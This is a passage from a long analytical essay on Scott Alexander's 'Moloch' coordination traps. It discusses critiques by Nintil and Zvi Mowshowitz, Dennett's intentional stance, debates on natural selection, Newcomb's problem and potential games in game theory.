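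Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply by the blogger Artir, proposes a way out. Someone tells their family at dinner that the system is absurd. The rule requires the relatives to kill the speaker, but they agree and they love each other, so the family stops enforcing it. They then talk to trusted friends one at a time until nobody is left to enforce the rule. The plan works only if informers are very rare. If each conversation carries a 1 percent risk of betrayal, the risk that someone has informed reaches one half after 69 conversations. But the plan suits a norm, because each person who learns that others agree has less to fear. It would achieve nothing on the lake, where all thousand owners already know that everyone would prefer clean water.

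Education has a similar loop, in which employers look for graduates of famous colleges because able students go there, and able students go there because employers look for those graduates. Science has both a norm problem and one that would persist even if the norm changed. Alexander says that a researcher who adopts stricter statistics alone will confuse colleagues, a problem that would disappear if everybody switched. He says the researcher will also have fewer startling results, and that problem would remain, because one person who went back to lax methods would stand out even more. A reader on LessWrong suggested a remedy that needs no coordination, in which each scientist praises people whose methods are a little stricter than average and criticises people whose methods are laxer. This takes little effort and slowly moves the average.

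The rat example doesn't depend on incentives. Ten thousand rats fill an island, and some in each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Art then disappears for the same reason the restrained foxes did. Alexander tells a similar story about tribes that took up farming, which may have made their lives less pleasant, and displaced the tribes that didn't. Cancer cells also displace their neighbours, until the body dies and they die with it.

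### Is there one structure?

Alexander thinks there is, and calls it a multipolar trap, a competition in which each party must give up something it values or lose to those who do. The parties are competing for X when they get a chance to trade away another value for more of it. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Afterwards everyone has about the same rank as before but is worse off.

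The fish farms fit this description completely. X is profit, and the value they give up is clean water. Once more than 700 farms have disconnected their filters, the farms that kept theirs lose money every month while the polluters still make some, so the careful owners go bankrupt first. Two-income families and the rats fit fairly well.

Other examples fit only in part. Nobody dies out in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and Nintil asks what value anyone sacrifices in it or in the dollar auction. Alexander himself says that education isn't a race to the bottom. Cancer cells have no preferences. Corporate welfare isn't a coordination failure, because the companies that receive the money and many of their employees want it to continue.

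Some of the essay's first readers argued about this on LessWrong. One thought Alexander needed the word "externalities", the economists' term for costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders. Another answered that the idea was broader, since one of his stories depends on customers not knowing about a pesticide in their coffee. A reader who doubted that there was a single concept said the essay conflated externalities, unequal information and attractor basins (conditions that a system slides into and has trouble leaving). Someone else found the central idea easy to grasp, and took Moloch to mean only the case where competitors in something like a market throw away their own values for an advantage that disappears once everyone has done the same.

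That last definition is good, and it covers the lake, the house-hunting parents and the arms race. But adopting it means dropping the self-enforcing norms and corporate welfare, which largely concedes the objection. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), the science communicator Liv Boeree narrows the term differently, treating Moloch as usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Her version leaves out the rats, who aren't choosing anything, but it lets us check whether a given situation has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

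Nintil divides the single god into a "Pantheon of Molochs" that separates ignorance, irrationality, perverse incentives and the flaws of human biology. It puts the dollar auction under ignorance, since a bidder who understood the rules would stay out, and one who understood them very well might open at one cent, sign an enforceable promise to outbid any rival, and win 99 cents. It puts Las Vegas under biology. Alexander writes that he saw Moloch when he looked down on the city at night, because no sane planner would build a forty-storey indoor replica of Rome in a desert. But by his account, the casinos exist largely because of a quirk in how brains respond to small chances of reward. Casino owners compete, but gamblers would lose their money just as surely to a monopoly.

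The objectors seem to me mostly right, and the test in the table shows why it matters.

 

Someone who has diagnosed "Moloch" still has to work out which of these traps they are in, because they need different remedies. Announcing that everyone will switch on the same day can end a bad norm, but on the lake people would soon go back to polluting. A fine would clean up the lake, but it wouldn't help the artistic rats unless it changed which rats survived.

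### What holds the process back

Alexander asks why, if these traps are everywhere, life isn't already as bad as it could be. He gives four reasons, and calls the first three bad because he doesn't expect them to last.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals there have more food than they can eat, and for a while they needn't compete. Then they multiply until food is scarce again. Alexander thinks that humanity now has a similar temporary surplus, and that this is why people can spend time on art and philosophy.

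The second reason is physical limits. A slave owner who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable at some point. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient and that many ancient owners did better by paying wages or letting slaves buy their freedom. Nintil answers that Southern slavery was efficient, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel. If so, this limit protected people much less than Alexander suggests.

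The third reason is that competitors often have to please somebody. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans can't let quality drop too far or the customers will leave, and it can't cut wages too far or the workers will. Competition protects people here, but only from harms they can see and act on. Customers lose that protection if the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes them ill without their knowing why. Workers lose it if a baby boom leaves five people competing for every job, or if someone invents a machine that picks coffee more cheaply. A rare bird that nests on the plantation has no protection unless buyers happen to care about it.

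Customers who object to a company's conduct may still fail to punish it. Slate Star Codex gives the example of Wanda's Widgets, which has a million customers who each pay $100 a year. Its only rival charges $150. Wanda does something appalling that earns her an extra $10 million and offends every customer. A customer who leaves in protest pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100, which she won't notice. Wanda loses money by her behaviour only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and a customer who expects that many others to leave can stay and save $50. So customers are much better at punishing bad coffee, which each of them tastes, than conduct they merely disapprove of.

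Coordination is the last of the four and the only one Alexander trusts. He reduces government to agreements and a way to enforce them, and finds the same two things in guilds, religions and friendships. Students who shun cheats, for example, are enforcing an agreement not to cheat. But enforcers have their own incentives, and officials who compete for votes and donations can fall into traps too.

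Alexander expects technology to wear down the first three restraints. New drugs could keep workers awake, and machines could make workers unnecessary. If people could copy minds as easily as files, the population could quickly grow to use up any surplus. Coordination might also improve, but he doubts it will keep up, so his essay ends by calling for a gardener powerful enough to kill Moloch.

### Does competition consume everything else?

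The essay's boldest claim is that trade-offs continue "until human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse". Alexander thinks the four restraints slow this process without changing its outcome.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on rationalist topics, replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the world doesn't work this way. He thinks that people who despair over Moloch are picturing perfect competition, usually without realising it. Economists use that term for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and no transport costs. In such a market, the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. A firm that sells a shirt for $10 and spends $10 making it can't add 50 cents to the seamstress's pay. If it spends $9, it can, and the owner's values start to matter. Real firms have different products and locations, and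 customers who can't be bothered to switch, so many of them have some room to make such choices.

Zvi then goes through Alexander's examples. He says capitalists rarely pay only the minimum wage, and coffee isn't regularly poisoned. Plenty of families spend a reasonable share of their income on housing, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most people die of something other than cancer. Scientists noticed that many of their findings were false and are working together to raise their standards. He more or less concedes the example of Congress, though he says he can imagine worse.

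One of his examples is now out of date. He pointed out that military budgets seemed stable, and that the United States had long complained that its allies spent too little. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed what they expected of Russia, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. Countries can evidently stay out of an arms race for decades and then join one.

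The best defense of Alexander is that he is forecasting where things will end up, which a list of what has survived so far can't refute. He agrees that life is good now and explains why. A variant with a small advantage can stay in the minority for a hundred generations and still take over, as the gene in the earlier calculation did. Several of Zvi's examples also look like successes for coordination, Alexander's fourth restraint. Coffee is one such example if it is safe because inspectors test it and courts punish poisoners.

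Zvi makes a better argument when he notes that people had plenty of things they valued even before they escaped the Malthusian trap. For most of history, the majority lived close to subsistence, with no large surplus to live on. If competition strips away whatever doesn't help people survive, it had thousands of years of favourable conditions in which to do so, yet people kept singing, carving and telling stories. This history is a direct test of the rat story and counts against it.

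A defender could reply that art helps its makers compete. One reader joked that a rat who painted himself with bigger muscles would get more mates, and that this was how art came to the island. Some human art may well have spread in that way, or by holding groups together. But then Alexander was wrong to treat art as purely a burden, and it becomes hard to predict which values competition will destroy. If everything that survives must have been useful and everything that vanishes must have been a burden, the theory rules nothing out. To test it, someone would have to measure how much a value burdens its holders before finding out whether it lasted.

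Zvi also has his own explanation for cases where values do get destroyed. He says that giving up everything you care about is hardly ever more efficient, and that people do it to be seen doing it. He says he hasn't yet justified this. It fits oddly with the rest of his argument, because he calls these people "Moloch's Army", and an army sounds much more like a group of villains than a market does.

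### How much kindness does it take?

Nintil attacks a different assumption, that people are 100 percent selfish, which Alexander's traps seem to require. Nintil suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would nearly be enough for niceness to win. There is evidence that people are kinder than the model assumes. Nintil cites an experiment by Khadjavi and Lange (2013) to support the claim that even actual prisoners often solve the prisoner's dilemma.

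Owners on the lake would still disconnect their filters if each counted a dollar lost by another owner as a loss of 5 cents. Disconnecting a filter gains the owner $299 and costs the 999 others $1 each, which the owner would count as a loss of only $49.95. For kindness alone to keep the filters on, owners would have to value another owner's dollar at about 30 cents.

Perhaps the 5 percent means that one owner in twenty is wholly unselfish. Then 50 farms keep their filters while 950 pollute. Each polluter earns $50 a month and each unselfish owner loses $250, so the unselfish owners are the first to close. This part of Alexander's argument holds up best. A few unselfish owners won't save the lake if their principles cost them money every month and can bankrupt them, and soon there may be none left.

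Besides kindness, Nintil relies on a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign it, and a court that can fine anyone who signs and then cheats. Under the Filter Pact, Mike could stay out and earn $999 because the others went ahead without him. Under the new contract, nobody runs a filter unless Mike signs, so he chooses between $700 and nothing. A little concern for others is also more effective here, since it only has to get the owners to meet and be honest about their terms.

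However, the contract gives every owner a veto. Mike could refuse to sign unless each of the others paid him $600 a month. Each of them would still have $100, which is better than nothing, and he would have $600,100. The lake's total income would be the same, as Nintil points out. But any of the thousand owners could make the same demand, and if two of them did, there might be no deal. Letting the contract take effect with 900 signatures would remove the veto but bring back the original problem. The signers would earn $600 each and the 100 outsiders $900, so everyone would hope to be an outsider. Nintil leaves such disputes to the courts, which would have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute in the first place.

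Alexander could say that a court with the power to fine people is the same thing as his King of the Lake. Nintil replies that enforcing a contract is "governance", which many bodies can provide, and that a government is something much larger. A real case came up in the comments. The fishers of Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia treat a stretch of sea eleven miles long and more than thirteen miles deep as their own, without waiting for a state to assign it to them. They also actively defend it against outsiders, which the reader who quoted the case called coercion. The case doesn't settle the dispute, because the fishers organised themselves without the state but used force to keep others out.

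Nintil also questions Alexander's sweatshop example, in which an owner would like to pay more but can't. Many owners may not care, in which case low pay reflects what they want and no trap is needed to explain it. One way to check is to see whether wages and safety stay poor at highly profitable firms. If they do, competition isn't the reason.

The evidence on whole countries is mixed. Nintil argues that if governments had to cut taxes and rules to keep business, the world would look like a giant Hong Kong. The reply cites Wheeler (2001), on air pollution in developing countries, and Prakash and Potoski (2006), on environmental certification, as finding no race to the bottom. It cites Olney (2013) as evidence that some countries do compete by weakening job protection. Part of the difference may be that a polluter's neighbours can smell the smoke and vote.

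Both critics make an exception for advanced AI. Zvi grants that "not today" would be no answer to an artificial general intelligence or another optimizer of that strength. Nintil sets aside superintelligence and a world of copied human minds as problems that nobody knows how to solve, and says that Alexander makes them seem closer by introducing them with examples about auctions and fish.

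## Dennett's intentional stance and its limits

Alexander hopes readers will notice how badly Moloch fits the picture of an agent, but to do so they need some idea of what a good fit is. Dennett worked on that question for decades, mostly with people, animals and computers in mind. In his view, it makes sense to treat something as an agent if doing so is an easy and fairly reliable way to predict what it will do.

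### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose a chess player wants to predict a laptop's next move. She could calculate it from the voltages in the chip and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would give the right answer even if the laptop were faulty, but it would take longer than anyone has. She could read the program instead. If it looks a few moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces and picks the line with the highest total, she can do the same with pencil and paper. Dennett calls this the design stance, and it works only while the laptop does what its makers intended.

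Or she could ignore the program and suppose that her opponent wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. She would then expect it to take her queen if she left the piece undefended. This approach, the intentional stance, means working out which beliefs and desires a rational agent would have in the system's position, then predicting that the system will do whatever serves those desires.

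The shortcut sometimes gives wrong predictions, since a weak program may overlook the queen. Even with a good program, the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 percent of the legal moves, as Dennett (1991) remarks in *Real Patterns*. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three. But anyone who can play chess can narrow the moves down that far without knowing anything about chips or code.

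The intentional stance can be applied to the laptop even if the laptop feels no ambition. Dennett doubts there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and behaving as if one had them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) says this view is out of fashion but may well be true. For the god-figures, what matters is whether the as-if description predicts anything. They don't depend on Dennett's view, because nobody seriously thinks that Moloch has feelings.

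### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answers philosophers who insisted that beliefs must either be things in the head, like blood vessels, or not exist at all. He starts with a much simpler case, a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. A computer then flips some of the dots at random.

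Sending someone the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Describing it as bars and listing the dots that don't fit would take fewer. By Dennett's definition, the pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

How much shorter depends on the noise. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so nine exceptions take 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list takes 2,250 bits and it would be better to send the copy. A cleverer code can pack the exceptions more tightly. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the best code needs about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where

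H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of wrong dots | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of exceptions | 90 bits | 900 bits | 2,250 bits | 4,500 bits |
| Best possible code | 73 bits | 422 bits | 730 bits | 900 bits |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the pattern is still real, but using it shortens the message by less than a fifth. With half of them wrong, it saves nothing, and Dennett says the pattern has gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

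People more often want to guess what comes next than to make an exact copy, and they can tolerate some mistakes, so Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Suppose Jones simply expects bars and is right three times in four. At even odds, he makes an average of 50 cents per dollar bet. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is right 95 percent of the time and makes 90 cents. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two bets for each of Brown's and earn more. Dennett thinks both men have found a real pattern, and that choosing between them depends on how much mistakes matter and how much work the calculations take.

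Astrologers, like users of the intentional stance, have an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett says the difference is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the astrologers' patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

Predicting from a pattern can take far less computation when the pattern is an agent's. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours that are on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's whole physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid perfectly. Some clusters of cells glide across the grid and others swallow them, and mathematicians have proved that a computer can be built from such parts. That computer could play chess. Someone who used only the rule would have to update a few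 trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to learn its next move. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could just look for a good move, though the prediction would fail if stray debris wrecked the machine first.

In this strict sense, a god-figure could compress a process without containing any information that the physics lacks. It could sometimes be wrong, as long as it saved enough work. But Dennett's definition requires only that a description be more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, which is a low standard. Nobody predicts the fish farms by listing every owner's thoughts. The formulas 700 − n and 1,000 − n already predict what a thousand owners will do, and they fit on one line. A god-figure may be more efficient than the full list of owners' thoughts and still be less efficient than the formulas.

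### Mother Nature's reasons

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo. Neither the chick nor its parents knew the reason, and naturalists were the first to think of it. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, and uses "Mother Nature" as a name for the process that produces behaviour to fit them.

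The reason for the chick's pushing is shorthand for a history of selection. In the past, chicks that pushed harder got more food, and more of them lived to breed. What pushing did for earlier chicks therefore explains why the chick in the nest pushes now. Dennett compares this to a bird's wing, which conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Selection can produce this kind of order from many small events that don't resemble it.

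Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who argued with Dennett for much of their careers, thought the shorthand hid a gap in the theory. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007), he asks whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In the Arctic, the white bears are the ones that match. A breeder could say which trait he had wanted, but selection has no intentions, so Fodor asks what makes one answer right and the other wrong.

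Fodor borrowed a comparison from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on arches, and where the arches meet they leave roughly triangular spaces, called spandrels, which artists have decorated. The arches can't be built without the spaces. Fodor thought the spandrels were a by-product because the builders wanted the arches. If cathedrals grew naturally, nobody's intentions could settle which part was the by-product. He concluded that biologists must either bring back a Mother Nature with intentions, who doesn't exist, or explain "selected for" without her, and he thought nobody had managed to do that.

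Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, calls the problem "intensional", spelled with an s. A statement is intensional if replacing one of its terms with another that applies to exactly the same things can make it false. "The breeder wanted white bears" can be true while "the breeder wanted camouflaged bears" is false, even if every white bear is camouflaged. Statements about what people want or believe are intensional. Fodor worries that statements about what was "selected for" are too, even though no mind does the selecting.

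Dennett replied in a letter to the editor, much of which concerns a different claim of Fodor's, that biologists were beginning to give up on natural selection. Dennett questioned whether even one had. On the main argument, he says that the idea of a spandrel presupposes adaptations, because spandrels come about only as by-products of something that was selected for. Fodor answered that St Mark's had an architect and that he had asked about cases without one, which seems a fair complaint about the letter.

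Other correspondents of the London Review of Books gave Dennett the argument he needed. Tim Lewens quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who distinguished selection *of* a trait, which concerns effects, from selection *for* a trait, which concerns causes. In the usual illustration, all the small balls in a box are green and all the large ones are red, so only green balls fall through a sieve. The sieve has no mind, but it sorts by size and not by colour. Similarly, Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagine that all the pale bears happened to be born on a Thursday. Only their colour helped them creep up on seals, so there was no selection for being born on a Thursday.

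Fodor replied that his critics were confusing how people find out about selection with what selection does. A biologist can consider what would happen to a bear dyed green, but selection considers nothing. He's right, but the sieve considers nothing either, and it would still stop a large green ball. When two traits have always gone together, one can cause the outcome and the other not, even if nobody thinks about cases where only one is present.

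His better point is that the theory of natural selection doesn't by itself determine which trait was selected for, so somebody has to study the bears to find out. But a theory of sieves doesn't specify how big the holes are either, and few people would call it incoherent for that. The critics disagreed about the bears. Simon Blackburn thinks that hares and ptarmigan, which change colour with the seasons, show that camouflage was selected for rather than whiteness. Lewens sees no need to choose, since being white is how a polar bear is camouflaged. If there are cases where the causes don't favour one description, Dennett's theory can accommodate them. He argues in *Real Patterns* that two people could interpret the same woman's beliefs differently, each predict her behaviour well and disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right.

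Fodor did show that biologists can use the figure of speech "Mother Nature" to state an answer once they have it, but can't find the answer by asking what she had in mind.

### Treating a cactus as an agent, and treating selection as one

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two habits that Dennett's language tends to blur. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it is treating the cactus as an agent, while one who says that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines is treating natural selection as an agent. Okasha calls these type 1 and type 2, according to the philosopher Robert Wilson's review of the book. He thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 often leads to confusion.

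Okasha's main condition is what he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, usually the organism's own survival and reproduction. A bird's eyes, wings and fear of hawks all meet this condition. If the parts work against each other, we can't say what the whole is trying to do. He points out that we also can't say what a person wants if their actions conflict badly enough.

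An ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke looks for food by day like any other ant. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there, where a sheep may eat it along with the grass. This is bad for the ant, but the fluke has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The behaviour is easy to predict if a biologist treats the infected ant as two agents, an ant that wants food and a fluke that wants to get inside a sheep, but baffling if she treats it as one.

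Reviewers of Okasha's book objected from both sides. Wilson says that unity comes in degrees and that requiring it forces fewer conclusions than Okasha thinks. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which pass only through the mother, stop the plant from making pollen. Okasha infers that the plant isn't acting as a single agent in these cases. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, or has decided to put up with being sterile as a male. But if we attribute enough extra attitudes, we can describe almost anything as an agent. Dennett's rule of thumb is to drop an interpretation when defending it requires claims such as that a woman fired a gun because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

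In another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks unity of purpose isn't enough to justify calling something an agent. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, but we don't think of a watch as wanting anything. Birch suggests that we describe organisms as agents because they also behave flexibly. An organism could do several different things, some of which would serve it better than others.

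Natural selection fails on both counts. It has no range of actions to choose from, and what it does to foxes isn't coordinated with what it does to rabbits. Even a goal is hard to name. An example that Birch takes from the economist Arthur Robson shows why the obvious candidate, "as many offspring as possible", doesn't work.

Imagine two types of animal that breed once and die. In half of all years every animal of type A has nine offspring, and in the other half every one of them has a single offspring. Animals of type B have either eight or one, but each gets its own toss of the coin, so in a large population they average 4.5 every year. An animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would rather be type A, whose average is 5. Over ten years, of which five are good and five are bad, each original animal leaves this many descendants:

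type A: 9⁵ × 1⁵ = 59,049

type B: 4.5¹⁰ ≈ 3,405,000

Type B ends up almost 58 times as numerous. Bad years hit all of type A at once, and because growth multiplies, a few good years can't make up for them. Someone could still give selection a goal by saying that it wants steady growth, but they would have learned that from the multiplication and not from thinking about what selection wants. According to Birch, Okasha concludes more broadly that selection reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions.

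Groups can pass Okasha's test, but few do. Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close the nest entrance each evening. Some have to do it from the outside, and they are dead by morning. But the closed entrance protects their sisters, so the behaviour makes sense as something the colony does. Colonies like this can come close to being agents because there is little competition inside them.

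The owners on Alexander's lake are the opposite case. Each is clearly an agent, and we can predict very well when Steve will disconnect his filter by treating him as someone who wants money. But the thousand owners' separate decisions serve no common goal. They would all like the lake to earn $700,000 a month, yet their decisions reduce its earnings to zero. If the farms merged into one company, its managers could pursue a single goal and the intentional stance would start to work for the lake as a whole, but the merger would also have removed the trap.

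Okasha's distinction separates competitors from the process of competition. We can safely ask what a firm or a fox is trying to achieve. Problems arise when people ask the same question about the process that links one firm or fox to the next. Azathoth and Moloch are both names for that kind of process.

### A bargain with Azathoth

HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), one of the posts on LessWrong's list of eldritch analogies, goes well beyond using Azathoth as an image. It treats evolution as a predictor with whom a person might keep a bargain.

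The title refers to a famous puzzle in decision theory. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega offers someone two boxes. The person can take both boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and Omega has already put $1 million in it if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

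People who would take both boxes argue that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both always gets them $1,000 more than taking only box B. The same argument supports defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. People who would take only box B point out that if Omega is right 99 percent of the time, those who do so get an average of $990,000, while those who take both get an average of $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about this, but both sides accept that the person's choice is connected to what is in the box because Omega predicted the choice and acted on that prediction.

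The box could hold a person's existence instead of a million dollars. Someone could then argue, roughly, that you have a bargain with evolution. You exist because of your genes, and they exist because they build people who have children, so evolution made you on the understanding that you would have children too. By this reasoning, if you would take only box B from Omega because that kind of choice gets the box filled, you should also keep your side of the bargain by having children.

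The opening claim is true if "build" means that the genes' earlier carriers had children. The error is in "on the understanding". Omega examined the person who is now choosing, but nothing in natural selection examined you. Your parents had you because of what they did, as their parents had them, and none of it depended on whether you would have children. Getting from "my ancestors reproduced" to "I exist on condition that I reproduce" requires a real agent who could form an expectation about a particular person and would not have let that person exist if the expectation had been different.

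We can tell the two situations apart by counting. Suppose there are 10,000 people who might be born, of whom 2,000 would remain childless. A god who predicted this with 99 percent accuracy and created only those it expected to have children would create 7,920 of the future parents and 20 of the others. About one living person in 400 would then be childless. If nobody is checking, all 10,000 are born and one in five is childless. Childless people are common, as we would expect if nobody were checking. This is roughly like finding that most people who took both of Omega's boxes received a million dollars.

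A subtler defence is that you and your ancestors may reason alike, so that in deciding not to have children you would in a sense be deciding for them as well, and you would never have been born. Some decision theorists take that kind of connection seriously. But it requires your ancestors to have had children because of similar reasoning, and most of them were animals that never reasoned about it. Even the human ones mostly had children because they liked sex and had no reliable contraception. The defence also depends only on how your ancestors reasoned, so it no longer involves Azathoth.

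A bargain also needs a second party who can keep it or break it, and evolution is not one. If you have no children, your genes may become very slightly rarer, but nobody will hold it against you, just as nobody will be grateful if you have six. The name Azathoth makes this easy to forget, although a blind idiot god couldn't make a bargain either.

### What would Moloch want?

To take Dennett's intentional stance toward Moloch, someone must first list its desires and beliefs. They then predict that Moloch will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true.

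In the lake example, the natural guess is that Moloch wants dirty water and knows what every owner earns. This correctly predicts that the owners will disconnect their filters, but the formulas give the same prediction, so testing the guess requires a case where the two differ. Suppose an inventor cuts the cost of running a filter from $300 a month to 50 cents. Each owner's own waste costs that owner $1, so running the filter now pays, and based on the incentives we would expect all thousand owners to switch their filters on. An agent who wanted dirty water and understood the situation would try to prevent this, perhaps by bribing the inventor or spreading a rumour that filters kill fish. No such agent exists, so the lake gets clean.

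A defender can revise the description by saying that Moloch can act only through the owners' love of money, or perhaps that he wants each owner to do whatever pays best. The second version gives exactly the same predictions as the formulas, because it restates them as a desire. Moloch would need different desires in other cases. In the country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks, nobody profits from the shocks, so if Moloch loved profit, we would predict that people would stop.

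Moloch might still be useful to someone who doesn't know the formulas. A newcomer to an industry could ask what Moloch would want there, guess that firms will cut whatever their customers can't see, and often be right. Jones also got rich with a cruder method than Brown's, but he had written down which dot he expected next and could count his errors. To test Moloch the same way, someone would have to say in advance which beliefs and desires he has in a particular industry, and what they predict that the incentives don't.

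## Describing a trap with and without an as-if goal

Imagining a god who wants dirty water would predict the lake's future poorly once filters became cheap. But some traps do behave as if something were steering them toward a target, and game theorists can check which ones do and work out what the target is.

### A quantity that rises although nobody wants it

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games that they called potential games. Suppose we can attach a number P to every combination of strategies, so that whenever one player switches and the others stay put, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. With u for the payoff of whoever switches:

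u(after) − u(before) = P(after) − P(before)

If one function P satisfies this for every player and every switch, it is a potential for the game.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a potential function P, which changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when only that player switches moves. Only differences in P matter, so we can set P to 0 when both players cooperate. If one player then defects, that player's payoff rises from 3 to 5, which raises P by 2. If the other player defects as well, their payoff rises from 0 to 1, which raises P by 1 more.

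| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total payoff | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The players' moves raise P from 0 to 3 while their joint payoff falls from 6 to 2. Neither player wants to raise P or needs to know about it. Apt's lecture slides *Potential Games* use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the potential is the number of defectors. The as-if goal of that game is to maximize defection, which is close to what people mean by Moloch.

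If the players have a finite number of strategies and switch one at a time, only when they gain by it, P rises with every switch. It can't rise forever, so they must reach a point where nobody gains by switching alone. An observer can find the possible stopping points by looking for the peaks of P, without knowing who will move first.

The definition covers only moves that one player makes alone. When two defectors sign a binding treaty to cooperate, each gains 2 even though P drops from 3 to 0. A fine changes P itself. If an enforcer takes 3 points from every defector, the first player to defect loses 1 and the second loses 2, so P goes from 0 to −1 to −3 and is now highest at mutual cooperation.

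A small change in payoffs can rule out an exact potential. If one player got 2 instead of 1 from mutual defection, P would reach 4 when that player defected second and 3 when that player defected first, so no single function would fit. P would still rise with each defection, whichever player defected first. An ordinal potential, which only has to rise whenever the player who moves gains, is enough for an as-if goal. Yildiz (2024) uses a similar game as an example of one in *Potential Games*.

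### One peak, two peaks or none

An owner who disconnects a filter on Alexander's lake gains $299, however many others have done the same. The potential is therefore 299 × n, where n is the number of disconnected filters. Each disconnection raises the potential by 299 and lowers the lake's total income by $700. Congress works the same way if a favour for one district costs the others a fixed amount. So does an arms race in which each warship costs 2, adds 3 to the builder's security and takes 3 from the neighbour's. Each ship raises the potential by 1 and leaves the two countries 2 worse off combined, and they keep building until something outside the game stops them.

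Norms that enforce themselves also have potentials, but with two peaks. Suppose two neighbours follow a rule they both hate, and each gets 1. If both stopped, they would get 3 each. If one stops alone, the rebel gets 0 and the other still gets 1. If the potential P is 0 when both obey, it is −1 when one rebels and 1 when both do. The better outcome is the higher peak, but the neighbours are stuck on the lower one because P falls if either stops alone. A harsher penalty for rebelling alone can make obedience the higher peak. If a lone rebel got −3, P would be −4 with one rebel and −2 with two. Whether the Moloch of a bad norm is "for" or "against" the norm therefore depends on the penalty.

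Matching pennies has no potential. Two players each show a penny. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they don't. Suppose both show heads. The second player gains 2 by switching to tails, and the first then gains 2 by doing the same. The second gains 2 by going back to heads, and the first gains 2 by following. Both pennies now show heads again, but P would have to be 8 higher than at the start. P can have only one value for each pair of choices, so a god of matching pennies would have no goal.

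A game can have an equilibrium without having an as-if goal. Apt's slides add a third option to matching pennies that gives both players a payoff of −1 if either of them chooses it. If both choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, so that outcome is an equilibrium. Players who start with heads or tails and always choose their best reply will cycle between those two options forever and never reach it.

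Some bidding wars are like this. Two firms might set their advertising budgets in turn, with a $10 million contract going to whichever spends more. The first spends $1 million and the second nothing. The second then raises its budget to $2 million, the first to $3 million, and so on until the first reaches $9 million. The second firm, now losing $8 million a year, does better by spending nothing, and the first can then cut its budget back to $1 million. Each firm gained from every move it made, yet both are back where they started. They waste a great deal of money, so Alexander would presumably call this Moloch too, but their spending goes in a cycle rather than toward an end point.

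The starving rats have no payoffs to compare, so describing their replacement requires a different function. The share of rats without art works, provided those rats keep their advantage however common they become. If the advantage shifted as their numbers changed, the shares could also cycle.

### What would the lake do if pollution worked differently?

A trap with a potential behaves as if it had a goal. So does a rock that rolls to the bottom of a hill, so we need another test for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become fussier. A rock just big enough to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

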